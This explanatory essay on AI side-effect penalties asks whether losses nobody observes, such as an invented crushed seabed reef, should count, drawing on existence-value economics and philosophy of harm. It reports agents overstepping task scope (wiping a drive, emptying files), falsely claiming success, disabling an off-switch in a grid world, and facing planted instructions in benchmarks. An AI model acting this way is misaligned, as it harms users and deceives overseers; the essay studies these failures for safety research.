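# Counting harms to people who never observe an AI system's side effects

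## Side effects and the people who care without seeing them

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI system makes to the world that its task did not call for. Researchers have proposed several side-effect measures, rules for scoring how large or how bad such changes are, and they often use the score as a penalty on the system's reward. The usual examples involve the loss of things somebody would miss, such as a vase or a file. An AI system could also destroy something that nobody uses or visits, and some people would still count that as a loss because they cared that it existed. Economists have argued about such losses since the 1960s, largely over dams, wilderness and oil spills. Philosophers have argued for even longer about whether anything can harm a person who never finds out about it. Both debates bear on what a side-effect measure should count.

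### Indifference to whatever the objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an influential early statement of the problem. In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for that. A vase of water stands in the path, and the robot will probably knock it over, since it earns nothing extra for going around. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short the sockets or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such harm beforehand. An objective that covers only part of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so a system that pursues it may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny advantage on the task.

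In 2016 this was mostly a thought experiment about robots, but software agents have since supplied real cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on file systems for AI agents, cites an incident in which the coding agent Antigravity wiped a user's entire D: drive after being asked to clear a project's cache. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps. One of the failures they flag is "collateral", an irreversible effect outside the task's scope. After each run, their grading program reads the databases, the agent's messages and the log of its calls, so it flags the damage whether or not the user would have noticed.

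### Baselines and penalties

A designer who cannot list all the vases can penalise change in general. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a form that covers most proposals:

reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer measures change from. The function d gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline, and λ sets how much that distance counts against success at the task.

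The penalty's weight, λ, matters because some tasks require breaking things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that must cross a room with a vase in it and an agent that must make an omelette. The first can avoid the vase by taking slightly longer, but the second has to break eggs. With a suitable λ, the penalty is larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the large reward for making the omelette.

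Choosing the baseline is difficult. If it is the world as it was when the system started, the agent has a reason to stop changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because eating it is an irreversible departure from the starting state. A better baseline might be the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing. However, an agent with that baseline, rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as in Lindner and colleagues' example of a system that is driving a car on a motorway.

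Distance from a baseline also doesn't show whether a change was bad. Lindner and colleagues point out that side effects can be neutral or even welcome, and that a good measure needs some notion of value to distinguish these from harmful ones. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences. This reasoning is more plausible for an office, where somebody put the vase on the table, than for the deep sea, which nobody arranged.

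Amodei and colleagues also describe the penalty for side effects as a proxy for not harming the interests of others, so a side effect that everyone likes does not need to be avoided. A designer who accepts this has to decide whose interests to include, and whether a person can have an interest in something they will never see.

### A reef that nobody will visit

Consider an invented case. A company runs a fleet of AI-controlled vehicles that haul equipment between two work sites on the deep seabed, and it rewards the controlling system for speed. The vehicles take a shortcut over a ridge and crush a cold-water coral reef. Nobody would ever have visited the reef, though a few boats fish the water above it. Four groups of people stand in different relations to the loss:

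- Fishers, whose catch falls because the fish they sold had sheltered among the corals.
- Informed admirers, who had read about the reef, cared that it existed, and hear that it is gone.
- Uninformed admirers, who cared just as much and never hear. They go on believing that the reef is there.
- Strangers, who had never heard of the reef but would have cared about it if they had.

The fishers lose income, and almost everyone would agree that a measure should count that loss. The informed admirers are sad or angry about the reef, so their lives have changed too. Uninformed admirers and strangers are the hard cases, because the crushing of the reef will never affect anything they experience.

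The uninformed admirer and the stranger are hard to count for different reasons. The admirer has an existence preference, which is a desire that a thing exist whether or not the person ever uses it or learns what happened to it. Once the reef is gone, that desire is unmet. The stranger has no desire about the reef at all. To count the stranger, a measure has to include preferences people would have had if they had known more. It is unclear how much more knowledge to assume, or how many other things people have never heard of would then have to be counted too.

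Some economists would leave strangers out. In *Whose Losses Count In Natural Resource Damages?*, Dunford, Johnson and West (1997) considered compensation after oil spills and releases of hazardous substances. They would exclude non-use losses expressed by people who don't know of the damaged resource and are unaware of the damage, since they reason that such people could not have lost welfare. The rule as stated covers only strangers, but the same reasoning seems to apply to uninformed admirers.

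A rule that counts only people who know of the damaged resource may exclude a great many people. In *Role of knowledge in assessing nonuse values for natural resource damages*, Johnson, Dunford and colleagues (2001) applied a similar rule to a telephone survey about industrial pollution in the lower Passaic River in New Jersey. Only 10 to 44 percent of respondents knew of the river, so the rule excludes 56 to 90 percent of the sample. Johnson and colleagues also require that a person want information about the damage. Of the respondents familiar with the river, 81 percent were likely to follow a news story about it, but far fewer would do research in a library or attend a public meeting. The Passaic runs through one of the most crowded parts of the United States, and the share of people who don't know of a reef on the deep seabed would presumably be higher still.

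### Use, option, bequest and existence value

Economists distinguish the ways a thing can matter to people and usually express each as willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to secure the thing or prevent its loss. Use value is what the thing is worth to people because they use, visit or consume it. The reef's use value is mainly the fishers' catch. People can also use a thing without taking anything from it. *Existence Value*, a textbook chapter by Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues, describes birdwatchers and hikers, as well as hunters, who would pay to preserve a wilderness area.

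Option value is what people would pay to keep the chance of using something later. Someone might pay a little now to preserve the reef because they may one day want to search its corals for a useful compound. Boardman and colleagues prefer to treat this as a correction for uncertainty in ordinary benefits rather than as a separate kind of benefit. Bequest value comes from wanting later generations to have something. A parent who will never visit the reef might want it to be there for their grandchildren.

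Existence value comes from caring that something exists. Headwaters Economics, a research organisation, gives the example of Americans who donate money for pandas in China and penguins in Antarctica, animals they will almost certainly never see. Bequest and existence value are both types of non-use value, also called passive-use value, and many lists include option value as well.

In *Can Nonuse Value Be Measured from Observable Behavior?* (1992), the economist Douglas Larson separates use from non-use more exactly with a thought experiment in which the price of every good connected with using a resource rises until nobody buys any. For the reef, fishing trips become so expensive that all the boats stay in port. Whatever people would still pay to keep the reef whole is its non-use value.

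### Krutilla's "Conservation Reconsidered"

Existence value entered economics in 1967 with "Conservation Reconsidered", an article by John Krutilla of the research institute Resources for the Future. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) places the article in the context of an old split in American conservation. Gifford Pinchot, a forester, wanted people to manage natural resources for sustainable use, while John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, wanted wild places left alone for their own sake. When San Francisco asked to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite, Pinchot acknowledged that people had private feelings about the valley's beauty but gave those feelings no role in the public decision. Natural resource economists sided with Pinchot. Krutilla had more or less done so too. His 1958 book on river dams, written with Otto Eckstein, treated wilderness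 preservation as a consideration outside economic efficiency.

By 1967 Krutilla had come to think it was a mistake to count only concrete and labour as the costs of a dam. What people lose when the canyon is flooded is also a cost, and if some people would rather have the canyon than the electricity, their preference is as economic as anyone else's. Krutilla wrote that the survival of a unique place is "a significant part of the real income of many individuals", and that some people value the "mere existence" of natural variety.

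Krutilla had two further reasons for leaning towards preservation. The first was that damming a canyon is irreversible, so even people with no present interest in the place might pay to keep the choice open. Krutilla took this idea from Burton Weisbrod's 1964 work on option value. The second was that technology keeps finding substitutes for timber and ore, while markets undersupply unspoiled nature and demand for it appeared to be growing. In a popular article of the same year, Krutilla (1967) warned that preserving places of great beauty raises problems that neither markets nor governments are well equipped to handle.

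Krutilla was thinking of members of the Sierra Club, the Wilderness Society and similar groups. The loss of a species, in the words Banzhaf quotes, "causes acute distress and a sense of genuine relative impoverishment" in them. But people feel this distress only if they learn of the loss, so Krutilla's description fits the informed admirers of the reef very well and leaves open what to do about the uninformed ones.

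### Why non-use value leaves no trace in behaviour

Economists like to infer what people value from their behavior. The fishers buy fuel and nets and spend days at sea, so if they make fewer trips after the reef is crushed, an economist can use the change to estimate their loss in money. Economists have no comparable behavior to use for an admirer of the reef who lives five hundred miles inland.

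Larson sets out the reason in a formula for what economists call pure existence value:

u(x, z) = v[f(x), z]

Here u is the person's well-being, x is everything the person buys, and z is the condition of the reef. The function f turns purchases into a single level of satisfaction, and v combines that level with the condition of the reef. A person with a fixed budget chooses between goods by comparing what a little more of each would add. The reef's condition may raise or lower what each good adds, but by the same proportion for every good, so it cancels out of the comparison. The changes in the admirer's well-being therefore "leave no trace in behavior", in Larson's phrase, and the admirer buys the same bread, petrol and cinema tickets whether the reef is whole or crushed.

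Resources' *How People Value What Nature Provides* accepts donations as partial evidence of non-use value, but only a small part of the population joins or funds environmental groups. People who care about a reef may also give nothing, because they benefit from its preservation even if others pay for it. For these reasons, most economists who want a figure for non-use value ask people directly in a survey, a method called contingent valuation.

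Larson doubts that the behavioural trace is missing. The formula requires the reef to be irrelevant to the choice among all market goods, and if its condition affects the appeal of even one, such as a magazine subscription, behaviour will show some sign of it. The formula is stranger still when applied to time, because a person who would not shift a minute of the day on account of the reef would not stop to answer a survey about it either. Larson asks whether such a person "can meaningfully be said to have experienced a change in welfare". Larson (1993), in *On Measuring Existence Value*, suggests that pure existence value may reflect the simplicity of economists' models more than the way people value things. *A link between behavior, information, and existence value* (1991) makes the related argument that people acquire information through observable acts, and that what they would pay depends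 on that information.

These replies work fairly well for informed admirers, who read, donate and complain, but much less well for uninformed admirers. Their past reading might show that they cared about the reef, but their later actions cannot reflect its destruction because they do not know about it.

Larson's paper also gives two accounts of existence value, and they disagree about uninformed admirers, the people who are hardest to classify. In words, he defines non-use value as the enjoyment a person may get "from just knowing" that an ecosystem exists in a healthy state. Uninformed admirers still think the reef is healthy, so they keep that enjoyment and lose nothing. In his formula, well-being depends on z, the actual condition of the reef, so it falls when the vehicles crush the corals, whatever anyone believes.

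### Counting a loss and measuring it

Arguments about existence value often conflate whether these losses should count with whether anyone can measure them. *Is Existence Value Appropriate for Regulatory Benefit–Cost Analysis?* (2020) lists criticisms of both kinds. Some concern the missing link to behaviour and the cognitive biases that distort people's answers, while others concern the ethics of using existence values in environmental decisions at all.

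Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone might hold that uninformed admirers have lost something but that no survey will ever establish how much. Someone else might trust the surveys but deny that the sums they produce belong in a public total. The loss may be real even if it leaves no trace in behaviour, though the lack of a trace makes it very hard to measure.

The distinction affects what kind of penalty the company with the seabed vehicles needs. If losses to people who care about the seabed but never learn of the damage do not count, the penalty can ignore them, however good the surveys become. If these losses count but nobody can measure them well, the designer needs a penalty that works with a rough estimate of them or no estimate at all.

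The hard cases also pose a measurement problem that other cases don't, because surveying people tells them what they would otherwise never have known. A surveyor has to tell strangers that the reef exists before asking what it is worth to them, and has to describe its loss to uninformed admirers before asking them about it. Both groups therefore answer as informed people.

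## How existing AI side-effect measures score a change nobody sees

Researchers proposed the best-known side-effect measures between 2015 and 2020 as formulas that a system could compute from its own model of the world, without asking people anything. Most have no term for what people know, so crushing the reef gets the same score whether or not anyone hears of it. Most also have no term for what people care about.

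Suppose a pebble lies on the ridge beside the reef, and nobody cares about it or would if they heard of it. The vehicles can crush the pebble as easily as the reef. A measure that counts existence preferences should give the reef the higher score.

### The world with the system and the world without it

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a way to keep a very powerful system harmless even when its designers choose its goal badly. Their system maximises

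U = u − μR

where u rewards success at the task, R is the penalty and μ plays the part of λ. They put an upper limit on u and none on R, so success at the task can never make up for a large enough impact. The baseline is a world in which the system never came on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the signal to start the system passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X stands for the signal getting through and ¬X for its failure to do so.

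R cannot simply measure physical difference, since every action rearranges particles and the differences grow with time. It should also leave out effects that the system could not have predicted. For example, Armstrong and Levinstein would not call it a high impact if an AI served apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then tipped a very close election partly because of them. They propose several definitions of R, three of which treat the reef quite differently.

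One definition uses coarse graining, which means describing each possible world w by a long list of measurements, V_w, and ignoring everything else. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any combination of values:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

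With millions or billions of variables, a system could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. But if no variable on the list depends on the reef, crushing it does not raise the score. Adding the reef to the list can still leave the score very low. Suppose the other variables divide the future into a million equally likely combinations, and the vehicles are certain to crush the reef. Each combination with an intact reef then loses a probability of one in a million, so R is one in a million. The pebble would score the same if it were on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum. A version that added up all the differences would count the full change, but it would still give the reef and the pebble the same score.

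Another definition depends on how much it matters to know whether the system came on:

R = max over u′ and F of |E(u′ | F, X) − E(u′ | F, ¬X)|

Here u′ is any member of a large set of utility functions, each of which assigns a number to how good an outcome is by some standard. F is a collection of other facts about the world. If learning X makes little difference to the expected value of any u′, the system has a low impact. According to a footnote, the AI or another superintelligence could select a set likely to contain people's actual or potential utility functions. The set should represent more or less everything people may care about.

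This definition can give the reef a higher score than the pebble. If someone cares about the reef, their utility function is higher for worlds that contain it, so its expected value falls if the vehicles are going to crush the corals, even if that person never finds out. Including potential utility functions might count strangers too, but it might also count a possible person who loves that particular pebble. Because the penalty is a maximum, one admirer who cares intensely determines it, and a million others who care a little less add nothing. The result also depends on how the designer scales one person's utility against another's.

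Armstrong and Levinstein's third definition equates low impact with being hard to detect. If no trace remains of someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine giving an ideal reasoner a random sample of all the data in some slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. They measure the share of the data the reasoner would need before the evidence favoured X over ¬X, or the reverse, by more than ten to one. A smaller share means a larger impact, so a working penalty would have to rise as the share falls.

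The ideal reasoner has access to data from the seabed, so it can count crushed coral as evidence even though no human goes there. But data about one reef is a tiny part of all the data in the world, and the reasoner would need an enormous sample to detect the reef's loss. Vehicles that scattered worthless gravel across a thousand miles of seabed would leave far more evidence than vehicles that destroyed the only reef of its kind, and so would get a higher impact score.

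### States that remain within reach

Krakovna and colleagues took a different approach in 2018. Their measure, relative reachability, counts the states of the world that a system can no longer bring about but could have brought about from the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ over s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states. In the undiscounted version, reach(x, s) is the system's highest achievable probability of ever getting from state x to state s. A discounted version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach.

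Suppose a vehicle can be at the western work site, on the ridge or at the eastern site. The reef and the pebble can each be intact or crushed, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The vehicle can drive back and forth and crush either object, but it can't repair them. At the start it can reach all twelve states. Once it has crushed the reef, it can no longer reach the six states in which the reef is intact, so the penalty is 6/12. Crushing the pebble instead would also cut off six states, so the penalty would be the same.

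The table compares this penalty with an older one, unreachability, which is 1 minus the system's chance of getting back to the baseline state.

| What the vehicle crushes | States still within reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The pebble | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The reef | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The pebble and the reef | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so a vehicle that has crushed a pebble incurs no further penalty for crushing the reef. Krakovna and colleagues observed this effect in a grid world where an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box in either direction is irreversible, but the shorter route leaves it stuck in a corner. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the shorter route, while agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one,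 because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable.

Relative reachability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the table, the second object crushed adds only 0.25 to the penalty. If the vehicle has already driven over ten pebbles of the same sort, crushing the reef adds 1/2,048, and a real seabed has a great many pebbles. People presumably care more about a reef when few others are left, but the penalty for crushing it shrinks as other things disappear. The measure also penalizes losing access to states in which the reef is crushed, so a vehicle that somehow made the reef permanently uncrushable would take the same penalty as one that destroyed it.

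Equal treatment does have the advantage of protecting things that nobody thought to list, including an undiscovered reef, but only if they appear in the system's model of the world. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) classifies side effects partly by whether the system can observe them, which depends on its sensors and how it represents the world. If the vehicle's map shows the ridge as bare rock, the example has only six states, and the penalty for crushing the reef is zero.

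Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people value some states much more than others, and suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. If each state with an intact reef counts three times as much as the others, the penalty for crushing the reef rises to 0.75 while the penalty for the pebble stays at 0.5. This difference comes entirely from the weights. Learning them from feedback brings back the problem with surveys, because people can only give feedback on a reef if somebody tells them about it.

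Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, offered a reason for keeping states within reach. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the system to do something else afterwards. They therefore reward it for remaining able to carry out tasks that it might receive later:

extra reward = β × D × Σ over i of F(i) × V_i

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and V_i is higher the sooner the system could complete that task from its current state. β sets the importance of later tasks, and D gives full weight to the state in which the current task ends and less to earlier ones. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal, so in the example, crushing either the reef or the pebble rules out six of the twelve possible tasks. A refined version leaves out tasks that would have become impossible anyway.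 Where actions have predictable results, this version gives the system the same incentives as relative reachability.

This justification fits option value better than existence value, since it treats the reef as something the company might need for a later job. It also gives the reef a weight close to zero once the probabilities in F are realistic. A haulage company will ask its vehicles to move equipment again, but it will almost certainly never ask for anything that requires intact coral.

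The 2020 paper also deals with slow damage. Some measures use a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that leaves a house with the door open, so that the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Vehicles that stirred up silt over a reef would likewise have no reason to clear it before the corals smothered. Krakovna and colleagues recommend starting the baseline at the beginning of the task, when the reef is still healthy.

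### The ability to pursue other goals

A penalty can also look at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the system a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its main one. These stand for other goals that it might have had. The system never has to pursue them, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could:

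penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i(s, a) is the expected reward for auxiliary goal i if the system takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), multiply it by λ and subtract it from the main reward. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses, since a system could otherwise become more capable by avoiding shutdown without being penalised.

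The measure is meant to leave room for correction. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine because its reward function is wrong, fixing the reward function won't repair the machine. Turner and colleagues expect that a system that can still pursue many goals will usually still be able to pursue the right one, even if nobody included that goal in the auxiliary set. They tested this in five grid worlds, with dangers such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. A version that learned by trial and error still disabled its off-switch in one of the worlds, because comparing one step at a time underestimates delayed effects.

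The penalty for crushing the reef depends on the auxiliary goals. If they all concern the vehicle's position, breaking the coral changes none of the Q values and the penalty is zero. If one goal out of thirty is to keep the reef intact, and all thirty are equally attainable, the scaled penalty is about one thirtieth. That penalty applies whether or not any human finds out, so an auxiliary goal can represent an existence preference quite directly. But someone has to include that goal, and give it more than a thirtieth of the weight for it to matter much.

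Random goals give the reef some protection by accident. Each goal assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, so its values almost always depend on whether the reef is intact. In the twelve-state example, ignoring travel time, a vehicle pursuing a random goal would go to the best state it could reach and stay there. The highest of twelve such numbers averages 12/13, and the highest of six averages 6/7. Crushing the reef leaves six reachable states, so it lowers the value the vehicle can attain by about 7 percent on average, as does crushing the pebble.

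Later work changed parts of this design. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q values with scoring functions of any kind and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee can cover only outcomes that the designer can classify as undesirable. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues shifted the focus from the system to other agents and defined negative side effects by how they affect those agents' agency. The fishers clearly lose agency, since they can no longer catch as many fish. It is less clear that the admirers do, because they were never going to do anything with the reef.

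### Impact as something that happens to agents

Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), later argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that impact happens to agents and is not primarily about changes in the world. In his view, an event is a big deal for an agent to the extent that it changes how well the agent can get what it wants. The post is part of the series *Reframing Impact*, in which he makes the case through thought experiments.

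In one of Turner's thought experiments, robots called Pebblehoarders live on the planet Pebblia and value collections of pebbles. All their pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which they consider worthless. This is a catastrophe for the Pebblehoarders, but humans would mind only if they felt for the robots. In another, people on Earth learn that humans are being tortured on a faraway planet called Iniron, which matters a great deal to humans but not at all to Pebblehoarders. Turner also imagines somebody jumbling stars that we will never be able to reach, which would hugely change the state of the universe but would not matter to us.

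The series separates events like these from an asteroid hitting the Earth, which is bad for nearly any agent living there, including a Pebblehoarder, which must be alive to hoard pebbles. Random auxiliary goals detect disasters like the asteroid well because such disasters interfere with almost every goal. The loss of the reef matters only to agents with particular values, and a Pebblehoarder would consider the loss of the pebble worse, so random goals cannot distinguish the two.

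The example of the stars need not exclude existence preferences, such as caring about a reef that nobody visits. Iniron is also out of reach in the story, yet Turner treats events there as important to humans. Humans care about the people on Iniron but don't care how remote stars are arranged. If someone did care about the arrangement, jumbling the stars would presumably have an impact on that person. A commenter, Kaj_Sotala, points out that moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to someone who can't get to either place. That is true of money because people want to spend it, whereas the reef's admirers value it without needing to reach it.

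Turner's argument can therefore account for existence preferences, at least when people learn of the loss. Whether it can do so for admirers who don't learn of it depends on an ambiguity that another commenter, johnswentworth, identified. Let u be a person's utility function and X the part of the world it concerns. A low-impact system could preserve the person's ability to attain high values of either E[u(X)], the utility they expect given their beliefs, or u(X) itself.

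Uninformed admirers suffer a loss on the second reading but not on the first, as with Larson's two accounts of existence value. The first reading will appeal to anyone who accepts the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can harm a person unless it affects that person's experience. But johnswentworth notes that it leads directly to deceit, because a system could keep expected utility high by misleading people. The second reading is hard to apply when people care about things that don't exist. A person may want ghosts to be happy, and it is unclear what a system would have to do to preserve that. Applying the second reading to the reef is much easier because the reef is a real thing in a known place. TurnTrout agreed that the formal theory was not yet precise enough to serve as an explicit objective.

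The thought experiments cannot show which reading is right, because anyone who considers one knows what happened. In the Iniron story, people on Earth hear about the torture, and readers then judge for themselves how big a deal it is. TurnTrout also describes the theory as an account of why people find things impactful, and people cannot find an event impactful if they never learn of it.

Another objection is practical. The commenter riceissa doubted that a system could judge impact in this sense without a detailed understanding of human values. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, replied that a slightly wrong set of auxiliary goals would probably do less damage than a slightly wrong main goal. That defence is reasonable when the danger is a system seizing control, which would affect the score under nearly any set of goals. It is weaker for the reef, where leaving one preference out of the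 set gives a score of zero. TurnTrout answered that attainable utility preservation should penalise behaviour that catastrophically disempowers people, but crushing an unvisited reef disempowers hardly anyone.

### True beliefs that become false

Crushing the reef does change something about uninformed admirers, because their true belief that the reef is there becomes false. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title term for changes to what people know or believe that a system's objective did not call for. Such a change can happen without anyone changing their mind. If someone eats the chocolate cake in the fridge while you are out, you still believe that you will have it after dinner, but you no longer know it, because it is false.

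Their remedy adds a reward when the system finishes its task, adapted from a method that Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, developed for physical side effects:

extra reward = γ × α × E[V(h, s)]

V(h, s) is how well the human can expect to do afterwards. It depends on everything the human has observed, h, which determines how they will act, and on the actual state of the world, s, which determines what results from their actions. The expectation covers the system's uncertainty about what the human wants. α is a weight, and γ discounts later rewards.

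Klassen and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal before a human comes in. A robot without the extra reward put all the utensils and dishes into the nearest cupboard. The human, who could not see inside, lost 7 points looking for the dishes in the wrong place. A human who would check only one cupboard never finished. In another test, the robot knocked over a wet-floor sign, and the human slipped and lost 10 points. With the extra reward, the robot put things back where the human expected them and went around the sign. The robot lost 4 points by doing this in the first test and 2 in the second, and the human lost none in either.

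In all these cases the human acts on a false belief and suffers for it. Uninformed admirers will probably never act on their belief about the reef. If V covers only what they do and what happens to them, the vehicles can crush the corals without lowering V. But V also depends on s, and designers usually write reward functions over the state of the world rather than over beliefs. If an admirer's reward function includes a reward for the reef's existence, V falls when the reef is destroyed, even though h stays the same. The formula can therefore represent an unseen loss, provided that somebody includes the existence preference in it.

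Klassen and colleagues point out that their method has no direct way to penalise false beliefs, and that some people may consider such beliefs bad in themselves. Adding this penalty would be a poor substitute for counting the damage to the reef. It would count a harm to admirers who don't know about the damage, but not to strangers, who had no belief about the reef. The company could cancel the penalty by announcing the damage, which would correct everyone's beliefs but leave the corals crushed. The penalty would also apply to an outdated belief about the pebble.

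### What agent benchmarks record

Many recent tests of software agents use a simpler method. The designers decide in advance what the agent may change or which harm to look for. A program then checks the records, whether or not anyone noticed the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Any change an agent makes that is not on a list of authorised changes counts as collateral damage, apart from a few bookkeeping entries. For example, an agent causes collateral damage if it cancels a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one, or if it replies to a customer as requested but also comments on an internal ticket. Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's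 goal, which an ordinary test of task success would have passed.

Ambiguous requests caused many of the unwanted changes. When two emails fitted the user's description, for example, the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant. In 38.8 percent of runs with ambiguous requests, the agent changed something without asking. The rate on the other tasks was 8.4 percent. Rates by model ranged from 5.5 percent of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

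SABENCH also labels damage by whether it reaches anyone outside the office workspace, and about half of it does. A rule that counted only the damage outsiders could see would therefore cut the overall rate from 15.2 to 7.6 percent.

Two features of SABENCH limit its use in the reef case. First, it measures whether the agent had permission, not how bad the consequences were, so a stray comment on a ticket fails a run just as a cancelled series does. An unauthorised drive over the pebble would count as much as one over the reef. Second, permission comes from the user. If the company approved the shortcut over the ridge, the benchmark would record no collateral damage, although the company never consulted the fishers or the admirers.

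Lia and Dipta's *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* uses "cost" to mean the share of tasks that an agent stops completing when its surroundings become less cooperative, not losses to third parties. They added up to four hazards to each of 618 tasks: a request from someone other than the user to change the task, instructions planted in a record, a message calling for a change in an app that the task did not involve, and an app error that did not show whether the agent's action had gone through. With all four hazards present, the average success rate of the 16 models fell from 69.5 to 31.3 percent.

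Their grading program flagged irreversible effects outside the task in 1.5 percent of runs without hazards and 20.0 percent of runs with all four hazards. Attempts to change an app that the task did not involve rose from 0.5 to 17.9 percent. When agents failed under all four hazards, their final message still claimed success in 88 percent of cases, averaged across the models, so the simulated users would often have had little warning. An evaluation that relied on what users noticed or what agents reported would have missed much of this.

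Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, studied harm that a successful result is likely to hide. They had an AI model slightly alter the instructions for 200 harmless programming tasks, making them vaguer or giving the agent more discretion, and write a test for a particular harm that might follow. In one task, a script has to append one file to another, and the altered instructions require that running it again not duplicate the material. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to touch.

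Chen and colleagues kept only cases in which an agent had both completed the task and caused the harm, then selected the 150 that other AI models rated highest. They tested four agents that weren't used to build the benchmark, which completed 95.1 percent of these tasks on average. The agents completed the task and caused the harm in 58.2 percent of all attempts, and completed it without the harm in 37.0 percent. All four were more capable than the models used to build the benchmark, so the problem persists in stronger models. These figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues chose the tasks for their tendency to produce harm.

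The tests check the state of the files after the agent has finished, so they catch lasting damage that the user would overlook. But each test looks for one harm chosen in advance and would miss a different kind of damage. The result is also a yes or no, so emptying a scratch file counts the same as emptying the only copy of somebody's research. Chen and colleagues suggest weighting harms by severity in later work.

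## Whether a loss you never learn of can harm you

A program can detect that an agent has emptied a file its owner will never open again, but that does not settle whether the owner has lost anything. The reef raises the same doubt about uninformed admirers and strangers. The case for ignoring them is a short argument:

1. To harm a person is to lower that person's well-being, which is how well life goes for them.
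2. Nothing changes a person's well-being unless it affects that person's experience.
3. A loss that a person never learns of does not affect that person's experience.
4. So a loss that a person never learns of does not harm that person.

The second premise is the experience requirement. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks the vehicles harmed the uninformed admirers has to reject at least one premise.

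### Harm and missed experiences

The third premise is false as it stands, because people can miss experiences without knowing it. Suppose a woman has never heard of the reef, but a crew would have filmed it next year and she would have loved the film. The vehicles crush the corals, nobody makes the film, and she does something duller instead. She never learns of the loss, yet it changes what she experiences. The premise holds only for people whose experience would have been the same had the reef survived. The reef example stipulates this for uninformed admirers and strangers, and for a remote reef it is probably close to true of nearly everyone.

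Philosophers also disagree about the first premise. On the most widely accepted account, an event harms a person if the person would have been better off on balance without it. This implies that a man who thinks of giving a friend some golf clubs and then keeps them has harmed the friend, who would have been better off with the clubs. Few people would call this harm. Such disputes are mostly about what to compare the outcome with. They do little to help the admirers, because the rival accounts also require the victim to be badly off or worse off in some way. The experience requirement is therefore the most important premise.

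### The betrayed man and the experience machine

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, considers the objection that nothing can be bad for a person who doesn't find it unpleasant, a general form of the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the objection were right, it would be no misfortune for a man if his friends betrayed him, ridiculed him behind his back and despised him while treating him politely, so long as he never suffered as a result. Nor would it be a misfortune for him if the executor of his will ignored his wishes.

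A defender of the experience requirement can say that betrayal is bad because people suffer when they discover it. Nagel suggests that people suffer when they discover it because betrayal is bad in itself. The same reasoning seems to fit the informed admirers, who grieve because the reef is already gone. However, their grief shows only that they think the loss is bad, and they may not think it is bad for them. People also grieve at news of an earthquake abroad without counting themselves among its victims.

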